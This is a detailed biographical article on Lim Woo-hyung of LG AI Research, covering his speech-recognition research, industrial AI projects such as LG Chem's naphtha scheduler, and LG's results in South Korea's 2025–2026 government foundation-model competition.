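# Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research: career, work and public positions

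## Education and speech-recognition work before LG, 2000 to 2019

Lim Woo-hyung (임우형, also written Woohyung Lim or Im Woo-hyung) is a South Korean engineer who has led LG AI Research jointly with the machine-learning researcher Lee Honglak since July 2025. Financial News (2025), reporting his appointment, described him as an expert in machine learning and speech recognition. Speech was the subject of both his theses and of most of the products he worked on before he joined LG in March 2019.

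LG AI Research is the LG group's central AI laboratory, in Seoul. LG founded it on 7 December 2020 to develop new AI technology and solve hard problems for LG companies, such as predicting battery life or finding candidate drugs (LG, 2020). Sixteen affiliates took part, including LG Electronics, LG Chem and LG Display, and the plan was to invest a little over 200 billion won in three years. Since 2021 the laboratory has developed EXAONE, a family of foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks). Within the group, EXAONE runs an office assistant called ChatEXAONE and a scheduling system, according to *Opening the Next Chapter with New Leadership*, LG AI Research's interview with both co-heads. K-EXAONE, the January 2026 version, has 236 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. The laboratory entered it in the South Korean government's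 model competition.

### Two theses at Seoul National University

Lim earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Seoul National University in 2000, then a master's in 2002 and a doctorate in 2007, both in electrical engineering and computer science at the same university. The years and thesis titles come from his own account. His papers from the period are consistent with that account and list him at the university's School of Electrical Engineering in 2005.

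The master's thesis, "Score Normalization for Text-Independent Speaker Verification Systems", dealt with checking a person's identity by voice. A verification system scores how well a recording matches a stored model of the claimed speaker. "Text-independent" means that the speaker may say anything, with no fixed password. Raw scores are not comparable because some voices score high against almost any model, and a poor telephone line lowers every score. Normalization corrects for this. One common form subtracts the average score that impostors get against the claimed speaker's model and divides by the spread of those scores, so that a single threshold can work for everybody.

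For his doctorate, Lim moved from identifying speakers to recognizing their words. His dissertation was titled "Statistical Approaches to Robust Speech Recognition in Adverse Environments", where "adverse" mostly means noisy. He also lists student projects on speech synthesis, cochlear implants and detecting disease in the vocal cords and larynx. Nam Soo Kim of Seoul National University co-authored all fourteen papers that Lim lists from 2001 to January 2009.

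### Recognising speech in noise

A speech recogniser cuts a recording into short frames, typically one every hundredth of a second, and measures each frame's energy in a few dozen frequency bands. The logarithms of those energies, usually transformed again into values called cepstra, are the features the recogniser uses in place of the raw sound wave. During training it learns which features go with which speech sounds.

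Lim worked on feature compensation, a method for recognising speech in noise. If a recogniser is trained on clean recordings and then used in a moving car, engine noise adds energy to some frequency bands and shifts the features, so a vowel no longer matches the training data. One remedy is to train on noisy recordings. Feature compensation instead leaves the recogniser unchanged, estimates what the features would have been without the noise, and gives the recogniser that estimate.

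That takes a model of how noise changes the features. If speech and noise are unrelated signals, their energies in a band roughly add up. Write x for the logarithm of the speech energy, n for that of the noise and y for what the microphone picks up. Then exp(y) is about exp(x) + exp(n), and taking logarithms gives the standard approximation:

y = x + ln(1 + exp(n − x))

In a made-up example with speech at x = 10 and noise at n = 8, y is about 10.13, so the noise barely changes the feature. If the noise rises to n = 12, y becomes about 12.13, which is just above the noise level and provides very little information about the speech.

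If n were known exactly, one could solve the equation for x. In practice n is an estimate, and errors in it matter far more when the noise is loud. In the same illustration, overestimating the noise by 0.1 gives a speech value of 9.99 instead of 10 in the quiet case, but about 8.5 in the loud case. A slightly larger overestimate in the loud case puts the noise above the measured total, where the equation has no solution. So the compensator needs independent information about what clean speech looks like, to use when the measurement is nearly useless.

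The usual choice at the time was a Gaussian mixture model, which describes clean speech as a set of typical feature clusters. In its plain form it treats every frame separately, although the mouth moves smoothly and each frame strongly resembles the one before. The switching linear dynamic model puts that continuity in. It predicts each frame from the last by a linear rule,

x(t) = A·x(t−1) + b + random error,

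and keeps several versions of A and b, switching between them as the speech passes from one kind of sound to another. Droppo and Acero (2004), two Microsoft researchers, had already used the model to clean up noisy speech. In their account the linear rule captures the smooth movement and the switching captures the way speech stays roughly steady for a stretch and then changes.

Solving this model exactly takes far more computation than the older models, whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the utterance. Nobody knows which rule was active in which frame, so an exact solution has to consider every possible sequence of rules. With two rules, one second of speech divided into a hundred frames allows 2 to the power of 100 sequences. *Noise Robust Speech Recognition with a Switching Linear Dynamic Model*, a Microsoft paper on the same method, describes the exact problem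 as intractable for this reason.

In *Feature compensation based on switching linear dynamic model*, Kim, Lim and Stern (2005) used the interacting multiple model algorithm, best known from radar tracking, to estimate the speech and the background noise at the same time. (Richard Stern is a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University.) The algorithm runs one filter for each rule. At every frame it blends the filters' estimates according to how probable each rule now looks, and starts the next frame from the blends, so the number of possibilities never multiplies. They called the approach novel, probably referring to the estimation method, since the speech model had been published a year earlier.

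The clearest performance figure comes from a related paper that predates the switching model. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Feature compensation technique for robust speech recognition in noisy environments*, with Lim as third author, combined the interacting multiple model algorithm with spectral subtraction, an older technique that subtracts an estimate of the noise from the spectrum. They weighted the two by the probability that somebody was speaking. On AURORA2, a standard test of spoken digits with added noise, the combination did 14.26% better on average, in relative terms, than the algorithm alone. Lim, Kim and Kim (2005), in *Feature compensation based on switching linear dynamic model and soft decision*, then added spectral subtraction to the switching model and tested the result on the same digits.

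Lim continued to work on the problem until 2009. Two of his papers from 2007 concern the statistics of "modeling error", the gap between the approximation above and real noisy speech. In the last papers, he tried to reduce the computation needed for the compensation. This work predates deep learning, when researchers built noise handling by hand from explicit statistical models. Commercial recognisers have since switched to neural networks that learn much of it from noisy training data.

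### Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom

Lim joined Samsung Electronics in September 2007 as a senior software engineer in the mobile division and stayed until April 2013. Until 2012 he worked on multimedia software for phones, namely video and music players and video calls. Only in his last year or so did he work on speech recognition and language processing for S Voice, the voice assistant that Samsung introduced with the Galaxy S3, and on S Translator, a translation app introduced with the Galaxy S4. His own account is the only source for his dates and duties at Samsung.

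In May 2013, by his account, he joined SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator. His affiliation with the company also appears in two papers. A medical study of January 2018 lists him at SK Telecom's HMI Tech. Lab, and an engineering paper of March 2019 gives an SK Telecom e-mail address for him. He says he led research on acoustic models, the part of a recogniser that links features to speech sounds, and on the "front end", which first cleans the signal and had been his doctoral subject. He says he also led the design of the software that connects a customer's device to recognition servers.

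The work went into T-map, SK Telecom's navigation app, from 2014 and into NUGU, its voice assistant, from 2015. He also lists speech recognition for television set-top boxes, transcription for call centres and, in 2018 and 2019, a system to detect voice phishing, fraud in which callers pose as a bank or the police. T-map must have closely matched the subject of his dissertation, since people talk to a navigation app in a moving car. There is no record of how well any of these systems recognised speech or how much of each was Lim's own work.

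### The AIX accelerator

By the late 2010s deep neural networks had made speech recognition more accurate, but they also required much more computation. Each request to NUGU had to be processed in a data centre and answered immediately. To do this, SK Telecom built its own hardware, AIX ("Artificial Intelligence aXellerator"), on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

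Ahn, Hwang and colleagues presented the system in *AIX*, a paper given at a European chip-design conference in March 2019. Lim was the seventh of eight authors, all from SK Telecom. In their tests on real-time speech workloads, AIX outperformed leading conventional processors by 10.2 times and a state-of-the-art graphics processor by 20.1 times. They attributed the gains to full use of the chip's arithmetic blocks and memory bandwidth. Responses came faster, and the company needed only a third as many machines.

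Ahn and colleagues attach the two multiples to performance and power consumption together, so neither should be read as a measure of speed alone. Xilinx and SK Telecom's earlier announcement, *SK Telecom Deploys Xilinx FPGAs for AI Acceleration* (2018), put the advantage over graphics processors at up to five times in speed and 16 times in performance per watt. The 20.1 therefore looks much closer to an energy figure than to a speed figure, and reading it as "twenty times faster" probably overstates the speed gain by a factor of several. Both sets of numbers come from companies with an interest in the result. Still, by August 2018 SK Telecom was using the chips for NUGU's live speech recognition, on cards that plugged into its existing servers.

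### Skin-image studies

Alongside his speech work, Lim co-authored six papers with the dermatologist Seung Seog Han between January 2018 and November 2020 on diagnosing skin and nail disease from photographs. In the first, *Deep neural networks show an equivalent and often superior performance to dermatologists*, Han, Park and colleagues (2018) trained networks on 49,567 nail images to recognise fungal infection. On two of their test sets combined, the networks did better than nearly all of the 42 dermatologists who looked at the same images.

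The last of the six is more informative because it tested that kind of result more rigorously. In *Assessment of deep neural networks for the diagnosis of benign and malignant skin neoplasms*, Han, Moon and colleagues (2020) used a skin-cancer detector from their earlier work, which they had trained on about 1.1 million image crops covering 178 conditions. They ran it unchanged on 40,331 photographs from Severance Hospital in Seoul, which had supplied none of the training data. The photographs covered 10,426 cases from 2008 to 2019, each with a single biopsied growth, so the biopsy result could serve as the correct diagnosis. Of these cases, 1,222 were cancer.

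The algorithm was compared with two groups of doctors. The first was the 65 physicians who had treated these patients and had recorded a diagnosis in person before the biopsy. The second was 44 dermatologists, who each assessed 30 cases and, like the algorithm, had only photographs. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers correctly identified as cancer, and specificity is the share of harmless growths correctly identified as harmless. The doctors' figures use their first-choice diagnosis.

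| Cases | Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,426 | Algorithm | 62.7% | 90.0% |
| All 10,426 | Treating physicians, after examination | 70.2% | 95.6% |
| Sample of 1,320 | Algorithm | 66.9% | 87.4% |
| Sample of 1,320 | Dermatologists, photographs only | 65.8% | 85.7% |

On photographs alone, there was no statistically significant difference between the algorithm and the dermatologists. The algorithm did clearly worse than the treating physicians. It detected about 770 of the 1,222 cancers, while the physicians detected about 860, and it raised more than twice as many false alarms, roughly 920 compared with 400.

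Most of that gap seems to come from the information each group had, and a second result supports this. The treating physicians named the exact disease correctly in 68.1% of the 1,320 sampled cases, the algorithm in 49.5%, and the dermatologists, who had photographs but no patient history or chance to examine the growth, in 37.7%. Han and colleagues acknowledge that dermatologists are not used to guessing an exact diagnosis from pictures, which may have lowered their score. They also note that the photographs were good ones taken in a hospital and that the patients had little ethnic diversity. Pictures that people take of their own skin could give worse results, and the study did not test whether using the algorithm improves treatment.

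Han and colleagues credit Lim with work on the concept, methods and software. Han is the only other author credited for software. Others handled the medical data, the statistical analysis and the writing. By then Lim was affiliated with LG Sciencepark, the group's research campus in Seoul.

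## Applied AI work inside LG, 2019 to 2025

When Lim moved to the LG group in March 2019, he switched from speech projects to making predictions from a company's own data, such as next month's sales or the remaining life of a battery. From 2022 his teams also worked on a system that plans production at a petrochemical plant, their best-documented project.

### Posts and titles

He started as a research fellow, a title for senior specialists. The Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Appoints Lee Honglak and Lim Woohyung as New Co-Heads* places that job at LG Electronics. The Org's *Woohyung Lim*, a profile on a third-party careers site, places it at LG Sciencepark, which was also his affiliation in the 2020 skin-cancer study. He may have worked for one company on the other's premises. If The Org has the order right, he led a data-intelligence project team and then a Data Intelligence Lab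 before becoming a founding member of LG AI Research in December 2020. He rose to vice president there and led the Applied AI Research Lab and later the Applied AI Research Group, though he gives no dates for either step.

By his own account, Lim led the Applied AI Research Group just before his promotion in July 2025. LG AI Research described his post in its announcement as senior lab leader and head of the Data Intelligence Lab, according to The Asia Business Daily and Financial News.

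These are probably two names for much the same job. In April 2024 he headed the Data Intelligence Lab and also managed software platforms, materials development and computer vision, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[Future Business Forum] Woo-Hyung Lim, Executive Director at LG AI Research Institute*. He lists a similar range of work under the Applied AI Research Group. In January 2025 LG AI Research (2025) advertised internships in separate Data Intelligence, Materials Intelligence and Vision labs, so anyone with all those duties ran more than one lab.

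That same month he became a general member of the National Academy of Engineering of Korea. The academy chose 48 regular and 69 general members for 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG Electronics CEO Jo Joo-wan Elected as Full Member*.

### Forecasting, fault detection and materials

Lim says his teams began forecasting demand and sales in 2021, and he also lists forecasts of raw-material prices. A time-series model of this kind predicts future values from past ones and other useful data, such as the season. A manufacturer can use the forecasts to decide how much to make, or whether to buy a material now or wait.

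The battery work began in 2020 and included predicting cycle life, predicting discharge capacity and detecting faulty batteries. Cycle life is the number of times a cell can be charged and discharged before it wears out. Ideally, a model can predict it from the first few cycles, which saves months of testing. Faults are rare, so there are few examples to learn from, and the usual approach is to model how healthy batteries behave and flag any that differ. According to Lim's dates, the two prediction projects had ended by 2022 and the fault detection work continued.

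The work on materials discovery also dates from 2020. It uses a model to predict molecules' properties and searches for those with good predicted properties, so that chemists synthesise only the promising ones. Lim also lists drug discovery, circuit-board layout, product recommendation and music composition, and, from 2024, visual inspection and document understanding.

He gives no accuracy figures for any of these. His colleagues published the methods behind two projects, the production scheduler and a technique for predicting molecular properties, so those two can be examined more closely.

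### Scheduling naphtha at LG Chem

LG Chem, the group's chemicals company, runs a naphtha cracking centre at Daesan in South Korea. Furnaces there heat naphtha, a liquid obtained from crude oil, until its molecules break into smaller ones such as ethylene and propylene, the raw materials for many plastics and synthetic fibres. The naphtha arrives by ship in varying grades. Staff must plan weeks ahead which tank to use for each cargo, which tanks to blend for the furnaces, and how to set the furnaces.

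These choices affect one another. If blending starts too late, a tank may overflow when the next ship unloads. Yet experts at each stage used to plan their own part by hand, as Yoon (2024), in *[AAMAS 2024] Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Application (Part 1)*, explained. Earlier automated methods also covered only part of the process. One required linear equations, so it left out the furnaces, which behave nonlinearly.

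Hong, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Naphtha Cracking Center Scheduling Optimization using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave the job to three cooperating agents, programs that each observe part of the plant and choose actions. Lim is one of the 20 authors, who come from LG AI Research and LG Chem. A user uploads the tank levels, the ships' arrival plan and the expected prices of naphtha and products. The agents then make these decisions:

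- The receipt agent chooses a tank for each cargo and the rate of unloading.
- The blending agent chooses which tanks to draw from, and how fast.
- The furnace agent sets the flow of naphtha into the furnace and the temperature at which it leaves the heating coil.

The result is a schedule for the coming weeks, which staff review before they follow it.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more. An untrained program cannot experiment on a working plant, so the team built a simulator. All three agents share one reward:

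reward = profit − Σ w(c) · cost(c)

Profit is the estimated revenue from the products minus the cost of naphtha and energy. Each cost(c) measures how far the schedule strains one constraint c, and w(c) is the weight given to that constraint. Hong and colleagues disclose one constraint, that the paraffin content of the blended naphtha should stay steady, and keep the others confidential. In a made-up example, a schedule with a profit of 100 and a paraffin cost of 8, weighted by 2, gets a reward of 84. A schedule with a profit of 95 and a paraffin cost of 3 gets 89, so the agents learn to prefer it. If a tank level goes beyond its limits, the simulated run ends at once.

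The agents also act at different times, whereas most methods for training several agents assume that they all act in step. The receipt agent acts only when a ship comes in, and one blend continues until a tank has fallen to a set level. The team therefore adapted proximal policy optimization, a standard training algorithm, to a framework in which a single action can last many time steps. They varied the prices and starting tank levels to expose the agents to many situations. To produce a schedule, the software runs the trained agents in the simulator and keeps only the best few candidates as it goes.

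### How well the scheduler works

Hong and colleagues ran human and AI schedules from 2023 through their simulator. The AI schedules earned more and met the constraints more often, but the paper gives no figures for either. The test also favoured the AI, because the agents had trained in the same simulator and could have learned to exploit its errors, while the human planners were working for the real plant.

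Scheduling the real plant was harder. In LG AI Research's *The winners of the LG Awards 2025* (2025), the project team recalled that work began in April 2022 and that six months later plant staff judged its schedules "not usable for real-world operations" because the software had missed practical constraints. Team members went to Daesan, and then met plant engineers every Friday, when some of the engineers travelled to Seoul for the weekend. The plant's weekly planning meeting began reviewing AI schedules in September 2023, but use was still around 10% in February 2024. It rose above 85% after a major update that August and has since stayed above 70%, although the team does not explain what the percentage counts.

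According to the scheduler paper, which appeared in May 2024, staff were already operating the plant on the system's schedules. But a month later Yoon, the paper's second author, was still describing an internal test. The plant was probably making some use of the system by then, but it seems to have relied on it routinely only after the August update.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2025) report the most useful measurements in *Enhancing Naphtha Cracking Center Scheduling via Population-Based Multi-Scenario Planning*, with Lim as last author. They acknowledge that the agents do not work well on their own, because one poor action can ruin a plan covering several weeks and a fixed reward cannot adjust when priorities change with the market and the state of the plant.

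Their remedy is a planner on top of the trained agents. It keeps several groups of candidate schedules. Each group has its own goal, such as profit or stability, and its own setting for how strictly it enforces limits. The planner copies each group's best schedule so far into many branches, which the agents then extend. When all branches have reached the same moment, such as a ship's arrival, the planner compares them and continues from the best. If a branch fails, the planner replaces it with a copy of a surviving one.

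They compared this with running the agents 1,000 or 10,000 times and taking the best complete schedule. Each test case started from a full description of the plant's condition. In the table, relative return is a method's best result divided by the best result any method found for the same case.

| Method | Cases with a complete schedule | Relative return | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New planner, full computing resources | 93.8% | 0.994 | 38.8 |
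| New planner, half the resources | 87.5% | 0.988 | 37.8 |
| Agents alone, 10,000 runs | 37.5% | 0.922 | 516.5 |
| Agents alone, 1,000 runs | 12.5% | 0.926 | 57.1 |

The planner is clearly better than the agents alone. But all four success rates are multiples of one sixteenth, so the test may have had as few as 16 cases; the paper does not give the number. The table also does not include human planners. Yoon and colleagues say the improved service consistently produced more profitable schedules than humans did in tests on past data, but they give no figures for this either.

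The agents alone failed in most cases, even with 10,000 runs, which is also a little odd because use at the plant had passed 85% a year earlier. The August 2024 update may already have included a version of the planner, or the test cases may have been harder than those in an ordinary week.

LG AI Research claims that the scheduler improves on human planning by more than 3% and adds more than 10 billion won (roughly 7 million US dollars) a year in margin at Daesan alone. The team had thought that 0.1% would be a significant achievement. Hong, in *Won LG Awards 2025 Customer Satisfaction Award*, repeats the 3% and 10 billion won figures, but he is the scheduler paper's first author and so not an independent source. Neither account explains how the team calculated the gain, or how it separated the scheduler's effect from movements in naphtha and ethylene prices, which can change a cracker's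 margin by much more than 3%.

Operators usually raised or lowered the temperature of several cracking units together, but in one case the AI proposed heating one while cooling another. Staff hesitated, checked the idea, found no technical objection and made it the standard for similar situations. At an industry forum in June 2026, Lim said that the AI had found methods people would normally overlook and that using them had raised operating profit (Shin, 2026, *Lim Woo-hyung, Director of LG AI Research*). By then the plant had become his main example of "expert AI".

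### Transfer between molecular properties

Materials research often lacks data. A laboratory may have thousands of measured boiling points but only a few hundred values for the property it cares about, because each one takes an expensive experiment. Transfer learning uses the plentiful data to improve predictions where data are scarce. *Geometrically Aligned Transfer Encoder for Inductive Transfer in Regression Tasks* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2023), with Lim as fourth of five authors, presents a transfer learning method for predicting numbers rather than categories. It appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024.

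Their model takes a molecule written as a string of text and turns it into a list of numbers, called a latent vector, from which it predicts a property. Each property has its own encoder and therefore its own set of latent vectors. The central idea is to treat these sets as different maps of the same curved surface. Two maps of one region may use different projections, but a position on one corresponds to a position on the other. If the model learns to convert between them, data on boiling points can help it predict a related property.

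Training adds several penalties to the ordinary prediction error:

total loss = regression + α · autoencoder + β · consistency + γ · mapping + δ · distance

The autoencoder term requires a point to return to where it started after being converted to the shared surface and back. The consistency term requires both maps to place the same molecule at the same point on that surface. The mapping term converts a vector from the data-rich property to the other map and penalises a wrong prediction there.

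These terms fix the maps together only at molecules in the training data. With few molecules, the surface can crumple between them. The distance term addresses this by shifting each molecule's vector slightly and requiring the shift to have the same length on both maps. Distances on a curved surface are normally hard to calculate, but a small enough patch is nearly flat, so a straight-line distance is accurate enough.

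Ko and colleagues tested the method on 14 datasets from three open databases, in 23 pairings of a source property with a target property. They compared it with training on the target alone and with several established ways of sharing knowledge between tasks. In one test they split the data by molecular scaffold, a molecule's core structure, so that the model had to make predictions for unfamiliar types of molecule. They report that their method outperformed the conventional ones. The method assumes that the two properties are related and that many molecules have values for both. A laboratory studying an unusual property may not have such data.

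The same line of research continued in papers that do not list Lim as an author. *Multitask Extension of Geometrically Aligned Transfer Encoder* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2024) connected more than two properties at once. This required setting how strongly each property should influence each of the others. With 40 properties there are 1,560 directed pairs, far too many for an expert to set by hand. *Scalable Multi-Task Transfer Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) had the model learn those strengths from validation data, which are kept apart from the training data. Prediction improved for 31 of 40 properties, and average error fell by 4.4% compared with fixed strengths.

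All of this concerns prediction on existing data rather than the development of a new product. LG's materials work has since produced one, a cooling fluid for AI data centres, which LG AI Research's *LG Showcases EXAONE's Real-World Industry Impact and Latest AI Research* (2026) says was developed jointly with the refiner GS Caltex. In a September 2026 column, ETNews' *[ET시론] AI 대전환 승부처는 현장의 암묵지다* (2026), Lim credited the fluid to the laboratory's EXAONE Discovery system, which he said was built on decades of experimental data from LG companies. Neither account mentions the transfer method.

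### What Lim's name on these papers means

Machine learning papers usually list the people who did most of the work first and the head of the group at or near the end. The head may have designed part of the method, chosen the problem, found the staff, persuaded a plant to cooperate, or done little more than comment on a draft.

Lim's role in these papers appears to have been mostly leadership. In both the transfer paper and the 2025 planning paper, the first three authors are marked as equal contributors, and he is not among them. He is listed eleventh of 20 authors on the first scheduler paper but is one of its three contact authors, which suggests responsibility for the project. The 2020 skin-cancer study credited him with methods and software, but the two scheduling papers have no statement of who did what. His name was not added automatically to everything his staff wrote. The two follow-up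 papers on molecules appeared without him in 2024, when he was managing materials development, so his place on the original probably reflects some involvement.

### The April 2024 interview on mergers and acquisitions

On 18 April 2024 The Asia Business Daily asked Lim whether a chief executive could decide on a deal from scenarios presented by AI rather than in an executive meeting. Lim said executives would one day use AI for major decisions such as mergers and acquisitions, and that LG would show something based on EXAONE "within a few years". Lim expected large AI models to play a key part by giving managers timely and accurate information.

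No such system existed yet. He said only "small-scale research on various elements" was under way, naming time-series forecasting and models that optimise complex information. A company could use such tools to estimate future demand for a takeover target's products or compare production plans after a merger. The results would inform a decision to buy, but they would leave out much of what determines whether a merger succeeds, such as the price the seller will accept and whether key staff stay.

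The Daesan scheduler's agents could also train on simulated weeks of plant operation, with a clear score at the end of each. An acquisition adviser would have much less to learn from and no obvious simulator to train in, because a company makes few large acquisitions, each one is different, and the results take years to appear.

In the same interview, Lim welcomed South Korea's new AI companies, including the chip designers FuriosaAI and Rebellions, but said the country lagged behind American companies and universities in fundamental technology. He also said the scale of American and Chinese investment was a concern. More than a year later, in his interview as the new co-head, LG AI Research quoted him as saying the laboratory was still "exploring" AI that provides business insights.

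## Appointment as co-head and the record since July 2025

Lim became co-head because Bae Kyunghoon, a computer-vision specialist who had run LG AI Research since its founding, joined the government. South Korea's Presidential Office nominated Bae to lead the Ministry of Science and ICT on 23 June 2025 (MLex, *South Korea nominates AI, tech experts to head ICT, SMEs ministries*, 2025). President Lee Jae Myung also hired Ha Jung-woo of the internet company Naver as the first presidential secretary for AI (Ahn, *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership*, 2025). Bae took office on 17 July (Financial News, *Bae Kyung-hoon, Minister of Science and ICT, Inaugurated*, 2025).

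LG AI Research named its new heads four days later, on 21 July, and they started the same day. In English reports, the Asia Business Daily called Lee Honglak an executive vice president, while Financial News called him a vice president. Both called Lim an executive director.

Large Korean companies usually have three executive grades below president, from lowest to highest: *sangmu* (상무), *jeonmu* (전무) and *busajang* (부사장). "Vice president" is the literal translation of *busajang*, so that was almost certainly Lee's grade. "Executive director" usually means *sangmu*, which was probably Lim's. Lim describes himself as a vice president before the appointment, but many Korean companies also use that English title for a *sangmu*. If both inferences are right, the two men were two grades apart when they began to share the job.

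### How the shared post works

Lee has been a professor at the University of Michigan since 2010 and is also the laboratory's chief AI scientist. He already ran its centre in Ann Arbor, Michigan. As co-head, he continues to lead research there, brings advanced methods into the laboratory and recruits researchers abroad. Lim oversees all operations in Korea and is responsible for expanding services based on EXAONE. His role is therefore close to his previous one, except that he now also runs the Korean organisation.

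It is much less clear who is in charge of EXAONE itself. When Lee took the job, he said he would keep developing it into "a world-class technology" and support its adoption across the group (Jo, 2025, *LG aims for global AI elite with next-gen Exaone platform*). Supporting adoption sounds like Lim's job, yet Lim has been the one to comment publicly on K-EXAONE at each stage of the government competition. No published account explains which of them the EXAONE Lab reports to, who decides how much computing power a model gets, who approves a release, or what happens when they disagree.

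The division is not strictly geographical either, as Lim seems to have at least some say in partnerships abroad. In LG AI Research's interview with the two heads, Lim answered the question about global strategy. He described work with The Jackson Laboratory, an American biomedical institute, on Alzheimer's disease and cancer, and a financial forecasting service with the London Stock Exchange Group. Lee talked about software agents, robots and "world models", which represent how a particular field works so that an AI can predict what will happen in it.

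Their first official event was the LG AI Talk Concert in Seoul on 22 July 2025, the day after the appointment. Lim described the laboratory's history and industrial projects, and said people had downloaded EXAONE models more than 5.1 million times, according to LG AI Research's *AI for industrial sites evolves into the EXAONE Ecosystem!*. Lee presented the newest model, EXAONE 4.0, and future plans. The laboratory also released a public trial version of ChatEXAONE, which more than 50,000 LG office workers were already using.

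### The government's model competition

The largest project of Lim's time as co-head has been the ministry's Independent AI Foundation Model Project, which Korean reporters shorten to "Dokpamo". It aims to produce Korean models that can rival the leading American and Chinese ones. Five consortia started in 2025, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom (Lim's former employer), the start-up Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI.

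The ministry resets the goals and scoring about every six months, after consulting the teams, and then eliminates at least one team. The remaining teams receive scarce computing power. Each had about 500 of Nvidia's B200 processors in the second half of 2025 and 768 in the first half of 2026. The number was due to rise to about 1,000 in the second half of the year, at a cost of 40 billion won (roughly 28 million US dollars) per team, according to Kim (2026) in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation*. 박 (2026) reported in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* that the last two teams will become the official "national AI" in early 2027.

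Bae's ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026 and the second on 18 August 2026.

### First place in January 2026

LG ranked first in Korea's sovereign AI project in January. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reports that Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung confirmed the overall ranking at the ministry's briefing. LG said its model, K-EXAONE, had the highest score in all three categories, which were benchmarks, expert review and user ratings. The LG team had built the model in five months.

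The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud because its model did not meet the requirement that entrants develop their own technology. The problem was the weights of its encoder, the component that turns input such as an image into numbers. The ministry also eliminated NC AI. The ministry had planned to keep four teams, as BizHankook's *'White Apron' Naver Eliminated* noted, so it held an extra selection, and the start-up Motif Technologies took the free place.

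That day, Lim called the result a "decisive indicator" that South Korea was becoming one of the world's top three AI powers, with K-EXAONE "standing shoulder to shoulder with global leaders", according to The Asia Business Daily's *K-AI Passes First Evaluation*. A contest among five Korean teams is weak evidence for that, since none of the global leaders took part. He also promised wider industrial use and training for AI specialists, and made the more modest claim that the model was a foundation for reaching the level of the world's best models.

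### EXAONE 4.5

On 1 March 2026, the day before the Mobile World Congress trade fair opened, Lim presented another model, EXAONE 4.5, to Korean reporters in Barcelona. The model takes images as well as text. Jang (2026) reported in *LG to Unveil ‘Exaone 4.5’ in First Half of Year* that Lim said it would be the best in the world among open-weight models of similar size. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. LG also plans to use the technology as the "brain" of KAPEX, a Korean humanoid robot.

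The laboratory released EXAONE 4.5 that April, within the promised half-year. By July, the interior ministry was using it in its service for reporting safety hazards, and the drug regulator was using it in its system for reviewing new medicines, according to 권 and 서 (2026), in *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개*. They give no test results that would settle whether the model was the best of its size.

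At the time of the Barcelona briefing, LG wanted to have a language model that outperformed every existing open-weight model by the end of the competition's second stage.

### Third out of four in August 2026

LG missed that goal by a wide margin. Its second-stage entry, K-EXAONE 2.0, came out on 31 July 2026 with 750 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the first version. Its average score on LG's own set of 24 benchmarks was 70.1, up about 11% from 63.3. Lim emphasised that Korean researchers had done everything themselves, including the design, the training and the systems for running the model.

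The ministry's evaluation used a different measure of general ability, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII), which combines results from many difficult tests. Motif's model scored 47, Upstage's 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31, according to *Top AAII Motif Eliminated* (Kim, 2026). Motif had the tenth-best score in the world with a model of 314 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as LG's.

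The ministry still eliminated Motif and kept LG, because the index counted for only 25 of the 100 points. The table combines the scoring rules and averages from 서 (2026), *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, with the highest score in each part.

| Part of the evaluation | Points available | Average of four teams | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAII | 25 | 9.48 | Motif, 11.9 |
| Korean government benchmark | 15 | 13.05 | SK Telecom, 13.4 |
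| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | LG, 29.5 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups, as users | 15 | 10.53 | SK Telecom, 11.6 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | LG, 7.6 |

SK Telecom scored 70.6 points in total, Upstage 69.9, LG 69.0 and Motif 65.8. LG placed third, just above the average of 68.8, after coming first in January.

The result depended heavily on the weights. On the published scores, Motif would have overtaken LG if the index had been worth more than about 38 points and the other four parts had been reduced in proportion. LG would then have been eliminated instead. Without the index, LG would have placed second, slightly behind SK Telecom. LG's model did well with the people who judged it but poorly on hard international tests.

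On the day of the results, Lim acknowledged that progress since the first stage "may look somewhat gradual" (박, 2026, *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전*). He called it a necessary technical step and argued that small models alone could not close the gap with global technology companies, so LG had to compete at the same scale.

This argument has some merit. The largest Chinese open-weight models had between 1.6 and 2.8 trillion parameters by then, so K-EXAONE 2.0 was still less than half the size of the smallest of them, and a laboratory has to learn to train very large models at some point. But size was probably not what held LG back at that stage, since Motif had just scored 16 points more with a much smaller model.

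### The dispute over the scoring

Motif objected, and others in the industry questioned LG's first place in the expert review. *LG Corp. Ranks First in Expert Evaluations by Dokpamo* (Kim, 2026) quotes an unnamed expert who said LG had enlarged its model but had not properly carried out supervised fine-tuning, the later training on example questions and answers. Another worried that the ministry had excluded the specialists who best understood model development, because many of them had ties to the competing teams.

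The expert review covered more than performance. Of its 35 points, 10 were for strategy and technology, 10 for achievements and plans, and 15 for the expected effect on industry and the wider AI sector. The ministry dropped each team's highest and lowest marks and averaged the rest. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports the ministry as saying that LG's model had rated highly for reliability and risk management. A model with a low score on the index could therefore do well in the review without anyone acting improperly. But the experts' questions and reasons remain unpublished, so outsiders cannot check how LG earned its marks.

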